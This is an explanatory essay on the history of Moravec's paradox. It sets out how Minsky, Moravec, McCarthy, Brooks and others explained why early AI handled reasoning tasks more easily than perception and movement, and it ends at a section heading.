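# Moravec's paradox: the original statements by Minsky, Moravec, Brooks and Pinker

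## Early AI programs and Minsky's remark that easy things are hard

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as algebra and checkers, were easy for early computers, while perception and movement, which people find easy, were hard. In 1961 a program could solve college calculus problems, but no machine of the time could look over a breakfast table, pick out the cup and lift it, which most two-year-olds can do.

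The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote about it between 1976 and 1988. Three others stated well-known versions of it: Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory at MIT, in 1986; the roboticist Rodney Brooks, from 1986 on; and the psychologist Steven Pinker, in 1994. The four explained the paradox differently and drew different conclusions from it, though people often quote them as if they had made the same claim. Minsky's version grew out of a robot that he and his students built in the late 1960s, when programs that reasoned were already doing well.

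### What programs could do by 1970

Most of those programs belonged to symbolic AI, in which a program reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things such as a chess piece, a proposition, or the unknown in an equation. Schank and Riesbeck recall that chess and theorem proving drew the most interest largely because people find them especially hard, so a machine that could do them would clearly be showing intelligence.

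Early AI research produced results quickly, and Minsky reviews the main ones in his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, found proofs in mathematical logic that college students thought hard, and a few of the proofs were rather novel. James Slagle's 1961 calculus program earned an A on an MIT exam. Around 1965 Daniel Bobrow's program solved high-school word problems about jet planes and the ages of uncles. Arthur Samuel's checkers program drew some games against the US champion until the champion learned how it played.

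These programs needed surprisingly little knowledge. Slagle's contained about 100 facts. Most were rules of algebra and calculus, and a few were ways to tell which of two problems was probably easier, so that the program could choose a promising next step. Bobrow's used a couple of hundred facts about words and many tricks. It treated "is" as "equals", and it contained nothing to connect "age" or "old" with time. This was possible because each program worked in a closed domain, meaning a task whose rules and possible moves the programmer can spell out completely. The person who typed in the problem had already translated the situation into symbols.

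By 1970, Minsky and his MIT collaborator Seymour Papert called programs for hard technical problems "almost routine", as long as the programmer could put the knowledge into restricted forms. They made this claim in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), written for the Pentagon's research agency.

### Cameras, blocks and Shakey

Around 1965 laboratories began to connect their computers to cameras and mechanical arms. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalls that AI researchers were still excited by their first successes and saw the robots as a richer medium for their reasoning programs. "Of course," he adds, "a few minor new problems did come up."

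The largest was the picture. A camera gives the computer a rectangular array of numbers, each for the brightness or color of one point, and a good picture takes about a million of them. The array doesn't mark where the cup stops and the table starts, and a white cup in shadow can produce the same number as a gray table in sunlight.

Minsky and Papert's proposal describes the usual way to identify objects from brightness values. The program begins with a function, *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*), that gives the brightness *z* at each point (*x*, *y*). It then computes how fast *z* changes from point to point, because brightness often jumps at the edge of an object. It joins the jumps into lines, groups the lines into objects and matches the objects against descriptions of known shapes. Every stage introduces errors that carry into the next. A shadow produces a jump where there is no edge, and two equally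 bright faces can meet at an edge without a jump, which can lead the program to mistake two blocks for one.

Researchers had mostly tried to perfect each stage separately, and Minsky and Papert reported that this had never worked well enough under real-world conditions. Minsky and Papert wanted later stages to send the program back to earlier ones. Their student A. K. Griffith's line-finder often missed real lines but seldom proposed false ones. A second routine checked whether the lines enclosed plausible shapes. The program then ran a slower, more sensitive test only where they did not.

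Researchers also made the problem manageable by simplifying the scene. The blocks world, a setting of plain blocks on a table, became standard in early vision and robot research. It left out clutter, patterned surfaces, soft or irregular things, and anything that moves by itself. Minsky and Papert conceded that working systems needed scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean", with few shadows or reflections. They wrote that they scarcely understood textures, and that handling a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones was still a goal. According to Moravec, even programs that were larger than those for chess, geometry and calculus, and ran on more powerful computers, could find and grab a block only "sometimes, with luck".

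The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) applied the same methods to a mobile robot, Shakey. According to Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, SRI worked on it from 1966 through 1972, and it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. Its planner, STRIPS, used a list of basic actions, each with its preconditions and the changes it would bring about. Given a goal, STRIPS looked for an action that would achieve it, took that action's unmet preconditions as new goals, and repeated the process until it reached conditions that were already true.

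Shakey's best-known task, which illustrates the idea, was to push a block off a platform. To do this, the robot had to be on the platform, which required a ramp, which in turn required finding a wedge and pushing it into place. The plan consists of these steps in reverse order. Moravec calls this Shakey's most impressive performance, though the robot carried it out only piecemeal. In 1984 he still considered STRIPS unmatched.

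Shakey's vision system took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, even though the robot's rooms had clean walls and only a few large, smooth objects. Moravec writes that the vision code was inefficient, and that Shakey's creators cared mainly about logical problem solving and left seeing and control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates. So the hour reflects low priority and poor code as well as the difficulty of vision. Moravec was hardly neutral, though, since his own robot, the Stanford Cart, came out of a project that put perception first. In a later caption in *Shakey the robot*, Moravec (1998) allowed that "on a very good day" the machine could form a plan and carry it out over a period of hours. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, a retrospective that Nilsson co-wrote, call the robot a seminal contribution to AI, which could be true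 of its planner regardless of how well it saw.

### Minsky's block-building robot

The robot at MIT was an arm, and its blocks stood on a table. Minsky told its story in *The Society of Mind* (1986) and used it to make a point about people. The book proposes that a mind consists of a great many small processes, called agents, that are each mindless on their own. Singh points out in an essay on the book that Minsky does not look for one basic principle behind them all. The book's running example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder calls on Find, Get and Put, which in turn call on See, Grasp and Move.

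Section 2.5, "Easy Things Are Hard", says that Builder really existed. In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students connected a computer to a television camera and a mechanical hand with touch and pressure sensors in its fingertips. Getting it to build a tower took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, and others recognized the hand when it came into view. When the vision programs did poorly, the team wrote more programs to check by touch that things were where they appeared to be. They then wrote programs to steer the hand around obstacles, to plan, and to verify that each step had gone as planned. The team ended up wondering whether even a thousand such skills would let a child fill a pail with sand.

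Minsky illustrates a hidden difficulty with a robot building a tower of blocks. A program searching for another block can find one in the tower itself, and unless something prevents it, the hand will pull out a block that is holding up the top. People avoid this because it seems plain common sense that a thing already serving one purpose is not free for another. Minsky does not report how often the robot made this mistake. He uses the example to show how much the programmers had to spell out.

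The camera can pick out the block in the tower, and the hand can grip it. The difficulty is working out which blocks are available, which depends on what the builder is trying to do. Minsky's "easy things" therefore include both sensorimotor skill, the ability to perceive one's surroundings and act in them, and the ordinary practical judgment that goes with it.

From the block-stacking robot, Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are far more complicated than the puzzles and games adults think of as hard. He then asked why stacking blocks feels effortless if it takes so much machinery. His answer, on page 29, is the line people usually quote: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best."

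Minsky reasoned that an ordinary skill depends on thousands, perhaps millions, of small processes. No part of the mind tracks how the others work, and each mostly detects only how smoothly the others are running. What we call consciousness comes into play mainly when something starts to fail, so people notice a simple process that works badly, such as long division, and overlook an intricate one that works perfectly, such as keeping a teacup level while walking and talking. Their offhand sense of which activities are simple is therefore poor evidence of how much machinery those activities need.

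A few pages earlier, Minsky adds a second reason. Children learn to handle blocks over weeks of absorbed play and then forget having learned it. Each new layer of skill hides the one below, so an adult asked how it is done can say little more than "I don't know." He calls the result an "illusion of simplicity". In a reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert made a related complaint. He objected to settling questions about machines by introspection, on the ground that being human does not feel like being a computer.

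All of this concerns self-knowledge. The section on the robot contains nothing about computer speed or evolution, so it differs from two other arguments. The computing-power argument is that early machines failed at perception because they were far too slow. The evolutionary argument is that old skills are highly optimized and so hard to copy, while reasoning is recent and only seems hard. Minsky's example, by contrast, is block-stacking, which each child has to learn.

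This difference also means that the argument explains why the difficulty came as a surprise but not the difficulty itself. Many unconscious processes in the body, such as the knee-jerk reflex, are fairly simple, so a skill isn't complex just because it is unconscious. Minsky's evidence for complexity is the hundreds of programs his team had to write. For the general rule about awareness, he relies mostly on common observation and cites no experiment in the section.

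### Earlier versions

Minsky had been saying parts of this for sixteen years. In their 1970 proposal to ARPA, he and Papert wrote that AI was generally quite advanced by human standards at puzzles and games, but that programs could hardly approach "the competence of a small child" at tasks that called for any understanding of space, time or people's desires. One of their examples requires no vision or manual skill. In a children's story, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A child can see that she wants the ball. A program can't work this out if it takes her statement at face value, or if it records only that Janet thinks poorly of the ball, because she is bargaining.

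They also contrasted two theories of such failures. Under a "power" theory, the remedy is faster or more parallel machines and better search methods. Under a "knowledge" theory, it is better ways to express and organize what people know. They called this opposition a caricature but still favored the knowledge theory, guessing that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world. Moravec later favored the power theory.

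Minsky's 1982 essay comes closest to the later saying. In it he asks why programs could do such grown-up things so long before they could do childish ones. His answer, which he already calls "a somewhat unexpected paradox," is that expert adult thinking is often simpler than children's ordinary play. An expert may need to know only a little, even if that knowledge was hard to discover. Galileo, for example, saw the need for calculus but could not invent it, and now any student can learn it.

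Minsky supports this with a count of facts. Slagle's calculus program needed about 100. Terry Winograd's program of about 1970, which moved toy blocks around in response to English sentences, needed on the order of 1,000, of more varied kinds, with more ways for one process to interrupt or correct another. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers two programs, uses round numbers and has no agreed unit for a "fact". Winograd's arm and blocks were also simulated on a screen, so none of the extra knowledge went into seeing or gripping, and the count supports only a claim about common sense. Some of the extra knowledge went into handling English, which Slagle's program did not have to do.

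In the same essay, Minsky gave another reason why common sense is invisible. He suspected that people accumulate thousands of mental "censors", processes that suppress a bad idea before it comes to mind. Observers see only that people make few blunders. An adult who never thinks of pulling a block from the middle of the tower isn't aware of deciding against it.

### Newell's "myth"

A year later, and three years before Minsky's book, Newell (1983), one of the makers of the Logic Theorist, called a belief of this kind a myth. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, he discusses about thirty disputes that had divided the field, and warns readers that he is a partisan in some of them. The remark comes in his account of "problem-solving versus recognition", a split he dates to 1955–1965. It separated researchers who wrote symbolic programs for games, theorems and puzzles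 from engineers who built systems, often learning networks, to recognize printed characters, speech and images.

Newell writes that the recognition tasks seemed relatively trivial intellectually to the symbolic camp. For that reason, he continues, "a myth grew up" that programmers could mechanize the higher kinds of human reasoning without much trouble, while the abilities that people share with animals and use without thinking were very hard to reproduce. The accompanying moral, he writes, was that recognition lay at the foundation of intelligence and problem solving was an add-on.

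He names nobody who believed this and doesn't argue against it there, so his objection is partly open to interpretation. He was most likely objecting to the ranking, which would have made his own life's work an add-on. Other parts of the same history also count against the idea that reasoning was easy. In the late 1960s, theorem provers looked set to become the engine of every AI system. Within a few years it was clear that they could manage only trivial tasks, and real mathematics seemed as far away as ever. Newell also acknowledged that the early programs could not do the "presumably trivial tasks" that people call common sense.

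Minsky's examples address only part of this. They show that finding and stacking blocks was not trivial, since a strong laboratory spent several years on it, but they do not show that higher reasoning is easy. Minsky did not quite say that it was. He wrote that expert thinking is "often" simpler than play, and added the footnote "but certainly not always". In 1970 he and Papert had already complained that theorem provers ground to a halt as soon as anyone relaxed the restrictions on their data.

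The reused block doesn't fit Newell's division either. Keeping track of which objects are already in use is planning, which belongs with problem solving, yet people do it as automatically as they recognize a face. The evidence from both men fits better with a division between closed domains and open ones, where nobody can list in advance what will matter. Newell's own example of progress in vision fits this division too. He credits Lawrence Roberts with bringing recognition back into AI in 1965 through a program that identified solid objects in a picture. The program relied on the assumption that the scene contained only flat-faced solids.

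## Hans Moravec: from the 1976 memo to Mind Children

Moravec's version of the paradox began with the Stanford Cart, a robot he programmed as a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s. The Cart was a wheeled vehicle whose only sensor was a television camera, and a mainframe computer steered it by remote control. Its hardest task was to travel about 20 meters through a clutter of ordinary objects. According to Moravec, it rolled forward one meter, stopped for about 15 minutes while the computer processed the pictures, and then rolled forward another. Crossing a large room took about five hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted.

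The program followed objects from one picture to the next without recognizing them, and judged their distance by parallax, the way near things shift more than far ones when the camera moves. Even this took the computer a long time. Minsky's work on his block-stacking arm had left him struck by how much there was to program. Moravec's program worked, but he had to wait for it, which may be part of why he blamed the hardware.

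### The 1976 calculation

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, dated 12 May 1976, Moravec (1976) tried to estimate how much slower the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, was than human vision. His unit of comparison was one simple operation on a whole picture of a million points, such as subtracting from each point the average brightness around it, which makes edges stand out.

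Moravec estimated the processing speed of human vision from three numbers. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points. The brain's visual cortex is about 1,000 times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, so he credited it with 1,000 operations per picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, which gives 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole million-point picture.

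A carefully hand-coded PDP-10 program needed at least 10 seconds to do one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. A full picture of a million points is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. The gap is therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec then allowed that a computer could skip parts of the picture where an operation wasn't needed, and cut the figure to about 100,000.

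The weakest number is the 1,000, because it rests on the assumption that the cortex computes as densely as the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which biologists understood far better. The result also depends on how the programmer uses the computer. Moravec estimated that programs in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language common in AI, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines, while rewiring the PDP-10's parts for this one job would greatly reduce the number needed.

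He checked the result with a different method. He supposed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off once a millisecond, which comes to 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10's maximum was about 10 million. Moravec called the ratio "about a million", though the division gives four million. The two estimates agree only roughly, and both assume that evolution wires neurons efficiently.

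Moravec concluded that AI lacked computing power much as early aviation had lacked engine power. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft were heartbreakingly hard to get into the air, he wrote, but with a strong enough engine a shingle will fly, and designers can refine the wings afterward. He added that most AI problems had "known brute force solutions" that were merely impractical on the machines of the time. His position closely matched the "power" theory that Minsky and Papert had described in 1970.

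### McCarthy's reply

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that even a billionfold increase in power might not be enough if the field's current ideas were inadequate. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps human-level vision". He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

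His best objection used Moravec's own numbers. If seeing one picture takes 1,000 operations at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could do all of them in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. So anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision could demonstrate it on a single picture. If speed were the only obstacle, the programs of 1976 should have been able to see an ordinary scene slowly, but they lacked a method for doing it at any speed.

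McCarthy did grant that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase. The next version of Moravec's essay comes close to a reply, though he may not have meant it as one. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) describes how slow machines limited his own work. His driving program took several minutes per picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to learn whether a change had helped, so each experiment lasted hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program another 10 or 100 times, which meant runs of days or weeks. One of them, taking pictures more often than every two feet, required very little new code and would almost certainly have helped, but he didn't try it because the runs would have taken too long.

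Slow computers delay the discovery of methods, because researchers find methods by trying things. This argument is better than the one about brute force, and McCarthy's objection doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't require that anyone already know the answer. Moravec still left the sentence about known brute-force solutions in the essay, word for word.

The 1978 version also states the paradox, ten years before the famous passage. Moravec first lists successes, including Samuel's checkers program, a chess program that won the Minnesota Open in March 1977, and an MIT system that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people trained in them. Computer vision, by contrast, could do tasks like checking whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. He writes that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones "that humans do most naturally", such as sight, hearing and common sense.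 He blames this mainly on machines being 100,000 to a million times too slow at the functions for which people are "specially wired".

Moravec's list includes common sense, as Minsky's did, although the calculation covers only vision. The calculation also can't explain why people should be "specially wired" for seeing but not for algebra.

### Mobility and intelligence

Moravec looked for the answer in evolution. In a section of the 1976 memo, he had already used evolution as encouragement, arguing that intelligence had arisen several times on separate branches of the animal kingdom, so it could not be as hard to build as people assumed. In an appendix to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he turned this into an argument for robots that move.

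Moravec observed that, with few exceptions, the only intelligent things in nature are large mobile animals. No plant or stationary animal has eyes that form images. He counted three separate cases of mobility and intelligence going together: the line from fish to mammals, the birds, and the octopuses and squid. The octopus is the most persuasive case. Most of its relatives are slow, nearly blind shellfish, and its last common ancestor with people was a kind of pre-worm with a few neurons. Yet in a Jacques Cousteau film, an octopus probes a corked fishbowl containing a lobster and, after several failed attempts, holds the bowl with some tentacles and pulls on the cork with another.

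Moravec argued that a moving animal keeps meeting new situations, which favor general methods over narrow ones. He thought the same pressure would apply to robots, and by 1984 he was calling imitating the evolution of mobile animals "the surest bet" for AI.

The three cases are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because birds and mammals both descend from reptiles that already had eyes and a brain. Many animals have also moved about for hundreds of millions of years without becoming intelligent. Moravec himself notes that brain size changed little through the amphibian and reptile stages, which he attributes to those animals being slow. At most, the cases show that mobility was necessary for intelligence in nature. They leave open whether an engineer has to start with mobility.

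By 1984 Moravec was using evolution to explain why robots lagged behind reasoning programs. He estimated that perception and muscle control had been developing for a billion years, common-sense reasoning for about a million, and deep thinking, which he called "little more than a parlor trick", for a few thousand. An average computer could add a million large numbers a second, far faster than any person, but he estimated that a whole human brain rewired as an adding machine would be 100,000 times faster still. He argued that people are bad at sums because their brains are badly organized for them. Since the brain is well organized for seeing, a computer has to match its full power at that task.

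### The passage in *Mind Children*

The passage that gave the paradox its name is on pages 15 and 16 of *Mind Children*, Moravec's 1988 book on the future of robots. The logicians Gurevich and Blass quote it at length in *On logic and generative AI* (2024). Moravec begins by recalling that in the early 1970s, some of the people who had written successful reasoning programs seemed to suspect that robots did badly because robotics attracted weaker minds. He calls this "intellectual snobbery" and compares it to the way theoretical physicists can look down on experimentalists.

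In a famous sentence, Moravec wrote that as demonstrations accumulated, it had become clear that computers could fairly easily reach "adult-level performance in solving problems on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

The popular version of the quotation leaves out "in solving problems", so that the computer shows adult-level performance "on intelligence tests". The full wording is slightly more modest, because Moravec credits computers with solving test items, which are closed tasks that somebody else has already set up.

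He adds that none of this is surprising in hindsight. For about a billion years, the animals that survived have often been those that could most quickly turn uncertain perceptions into the right action. The large sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold that experience. He calls reasoning, by contrast, "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people have not yet mastered it. Moravec concludes that it is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems difficult when people do it. He then praises STRIPS, Shakey's planner.

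The figures for computer speed appear elsewhere in the book, so readers who know only the quoted passage tend to miss that Moravec argued from computing power as well as from evolution. The two arguments are independent. McCarthy, for example, could have accepted everything Moravec said about a billion years of evolution and still replied that a clever enough program would run on a PDP-10.

### Did perception only need faster computers?

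The best evidence for the computing-power argument came after *Mind Children*. Moravec (1998) points out in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary of a chapter from his next book, that the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Computing power got much cheaper, but the amount spent on each machine fell just as fast, from $10 million for supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 for workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 speeds rose, reaching more than 100 MIPS in 1997, and programs began to read printed text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

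The timing fits Moravec's view, but he chose which fields to consider. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by the amount of knowledge in a program, where progress need not follow hardware at all. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

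Moravec didn't quite endorse that. He worked through scenarios in which ten researchers, each with $10 million a year of computing, would get fast enough machines six years sooner than a thousand ordinary researchers would, but he judged that ten people couldn't do enough trial and error to use them. He conceded more about knowledge, writing that human intuition needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". That makes speed necessary but not sufficient, which is close to what McCarthy had conceded in 1976.

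The later history of computer vision partly supports both Moravec and McCarthy. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) dates the breakthrough in recognizing objects to 2012 or 2013. It came from deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simple units learns from examples. He writes that the main ideas were largely in place in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but that the breakthrough was not possible until researchers started using graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations at once. So Moravec was right that progress in vision depended on better hardware. McCarthy was also right, because the method that eventually worked was not one Moravec had when he said the solutions were known.

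### Are old skills harder to copy?

The evolutionary argument has more steps than Moravec's prose suggests:

1. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract reasoning for a very short time.
2. The longer selection works on a skill, the more efficiently the brain performs it.
3. A skill that the brain performs efficiently feels easy, however much computation it takes.
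4. Engineers find it harder to match the brain where it is efficient than where it is not.
5. So machines will find perception and movement hard, and reasoning comparatively easy.

The first step is sound in outline, although Moravec raised his estimate of the age of abstract thought from a few thousand years in 1984 to perhaps 100,000 in 1988. The second is less sound, because selection can stop improving a skill once it is good enough. McCarthy had also remarked in 1976 that most of evolution's time apparently went into very simple organisms. His comment that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution" bears on the fourth step. Biology's efficiency is hard to match, but an engineer may be able to match it by a route that animals never had.

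Moravec's argument also risks being circular. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he went further than in 1988 and called reasoning much easier "in an absolute sense". He estimated that average computers were a million times more capable than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception. He had independent evidence for vision, because biologists had traced the retina's circuits and he could compare them with programs, but he had no similar evidence for reasoning. The main reason to think that brains do chess inefficiently was that computers could match them at it, which was the fact he wanted to explain.

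Narayanan raises a different objection, which he offers as speculation. He writes that reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps there is no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning that a machine could acquire without those older abilities. If so, Moravec's argument starts from a false premise, that reasoning and perception are separate skills of different ages. Programs like STRIPS don't refute this objection, since in his view symbolic reasoning works well only in closed domains.

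Moravec had already conceded much of this. In the sentence about the thin veneer, he adds that reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by this much older" sensorimotor knowledge. This is odd, because he had just credited computers, which had no such knowledge, with adult-level problem solving. The two claims are compatible only if problems in tests and checkers can be solved without that knowledge because a person has already put them into symbols.

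Moravec more or less said so in 1991. He wrote that reasoning programs use small amounts of clean information that people have prepared, and that they lack common sense, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. His remedy was to build the perceptual foundation first and connect a reasoning program to it later. So Moravec and Narayanan agree that reasoning about the open world needs the older knowledge, but they differ on whether engineers can build the reasoner separately and plug it in. The questioner in Gurevich and Blass's dialogue has a simpler doubt and doesn't "buy" that slow, deliberate thinking is intrinsically easy. Chess partly supports this doubt. By Moravec's own figures, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 calculated moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer would, with 3,000 times the computing power he thought equivalent to a retina.

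### The forecasts

If machines lack only speed, then their current speed and rate of improvement are enough to predict when they will catch up. Moravec made such forecasts repeatedly, and he began the later ones with the retina. He estimated that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so it does the work of a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

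Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls scaling up from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation". In *Mind Children* he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second. For the 1998 book he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. The researcher Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was a fair sample, since it is flat and unusually specialized. His own rough count, based on signals between columns of cells in the cortex, was 100 times higher again. Moravec replied that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too high or too low.

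| Written | Power needed to match a person | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About a million PDP-10s | About 1986, for $1 million |
| 1984 | A million medium-sized computers | About 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion operations a second | In cheap machines in the 2020s |

People still argue about what Moravec forecast in 1988. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written partly as an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky (2021) has Moravec projecting human-level AI for about 2010. In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this most likely a misreading and quoted the sentence from the book that gives the two prices in the table, which is about hardware. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found that Moravec predicts in the book that machines will surpass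 people in every important way within about 50 years, or by around 2038.

McCarthy read the manuscript for Harvard University Press in 1986 and recommended publication. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He also wanted Moravec to be franker about the book's wishful thinking.

Moravec was right about at least the nearer extrapolation. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) reports that Virginia Tech had just connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. That was cheaper than he had predicted in 1988, and six years early. By then he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain tenfold, and nobody was using such machines to run robots. Seegrid was building vehicles that steered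 by sight on about a billion operations a second, which Moravec equated roughly with the brainpower of a guppy.

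## Rodney Brooks's case for building simple robots first

As a graduate student in 1977, Rodney Brooks worked on the Stanford Cart with Moravec. Both men came to think that AI had neglected perception and movement. Moravec wanted computers fast enough to handle both, while Brooks, who was building robots at MIT by the mid-1980s, wanted machines that needed far less computing, starting with insect-like abilities. His approach, which became known as behavior-based robotics, builds a robot from many simple links between sensing and acting, with no central reasoner.

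Fernholz, in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, quotes a 1997 documentary in which Brooks said that he likes to find an assumption everyone in a field shares and negate it. In AI, he negated the assumption that an intelligent machine first builds a symbolic description of the world and then reasons about it. He made his case in *Intelligence without Representation*, which circulated from the mid-1980s and appeared in a journal in 1991. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, repeated part of the argument and described the robots.

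### The evolutionary timeline

Both papers contain much the same history of life, with these dates:

| Event | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion years ago |
| First fish and other vertebrates | 550 million years ago |
| Insects | 450 million years ago |
| Mammals | 250 million years ago |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million years ago |
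| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 19,000 years ago |
| Writing | Less than 5,000 years ago |
| Expert knowledge | The last few hundred years |

Brooks inferred that language, problem solving and reason are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined that essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He argued that this ability is harder, since most of evolutionary time went into developing it.

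Some of Brooks's dates are inaccurate. Agriculture, for example, began about 12,000 years ago. The bigger problem is that, on his own dates, almost 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, and most of that time went into the evolution of cells and plants, which neither see nor walk. Counting from the first fish is fairer, and it still gives animals about 200 times as long as humans have had.

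Even so, a short development time doesn't prove that reasoning is simple. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) offered another explanation in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply that appeared directly after Brooks's paper in the same journal. He pointed out that people pass on what they learn through language and culture, which is much faster than passing it on through genes. That accounts well for writing and expert knowledge but less well for language itself, since the capacity for language had to evolve before anyone could use it to teach.

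Brooks also considered the objection that evolution may have sped up because it had hit on symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and begin there. He answered that mobile robots based on symbols had performed worse than his own, because symbols designed without regard to a robot's sensors and motors don't fit them. This is evidence only about the robots of the 1980s, and the comparison was uneven because the robots attempted different tasks. Shakey, which used symbols, could plan a sequence of steps to push a block off a platform, which none of Brooks's robots attempted.

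The timeline resembles Moravec's, and Brooks credited Moravec with arguing "rather eloquently" that mobility and sharp vision are a necessary basis for intelligence. But Moravec's argument depends on old skills being highly optimized, whereas Brooks wrote in *Intelligence without reason*, another 1991 paper, that evolution had patched animals together from earlier working systems, and that its solutions for much of intelligence may be "terribly suboptimal". So for Brooks the long timeline shows that sensorimotor skill was hard to evolve, not that brains perform it with an efficiency engineers will struggle to match.

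### The chair and the bananas

Brooks's best argument in *Intelligence without Representation* is about how a symbolic program represents a chair, and it doesn't depend on evolution. The program may contain only two facts about chairs, that a person can sit on one and that a person can stand on one. Those facts are enough for a classic planning puzzle in which a hungry person sees bananas hanging out of reach and has to think of standing on the chair.

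Real chairs vary in size, shape, strength and material, and no vision program of the time could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary pictures. A young child can look at a photograph of the room and suggest what to do, but researchers never gave a program the puzzle as a photograph. They reduced the scene to a person, a chair and some bananas, and left the program to search the possible moves. Brooks called this abstraction "the essence of intelligence and the hard part" of the problem.

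A vision system also cannot deliver one abstraction that suits every task. The 1990 paper gives the example of a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what, which is enough for reaching the fruit but useless for deciding whether it is rotten.

Brooks's criticism weakens the first half of the paradox, because a program that starts from a prepared description does only part of what an adult does. The criticism applies better to planning than to mathematics, since a student taking a calculus exam receives the problems as symbols, just as Slagle's calculus program did.

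Brooks thought the field was copying the wrong features of intelligence, and he illustrated this with a story about aviation. In the story, researchers from the 1890s travel forward in time and spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. They return encouraged and start copying the seats and double-pane windows. Moravec had also told a story about aviation, but his was about a lack of engine power.

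### The physical grounding hypothesis

In the 1990 paper, Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis as an alternative to the symbol system hypothesis, the view that intelligence operates on a system of symbols. His hypothesis holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. In practice, the machine must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, rather than relying on typed input and output.

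Brooks added that once builders accept this, the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely", because "the world is its own best model". A stored map of a room goes out of date when someone moves a chair, and it contains only what the mapmaker thought to include. A robot that senses the right things often enough can instead look at the room itself, which is always current and complete.

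"Elephants Don't Play Chess" is a reply to people who told Brooks that his robots would never do some particular task and concluded that AI should go back to symbols. Brooks replied that nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He acknowledged that this defense was harder for him to make, because the makers of a medical program claim only that it works in medicine, while he claimed to have found the foundation of all intelligence. He asked for the same patience that symbolic AI had received, and said that evidence would have to settle whether his hypothesis was right.

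### How Allen worked

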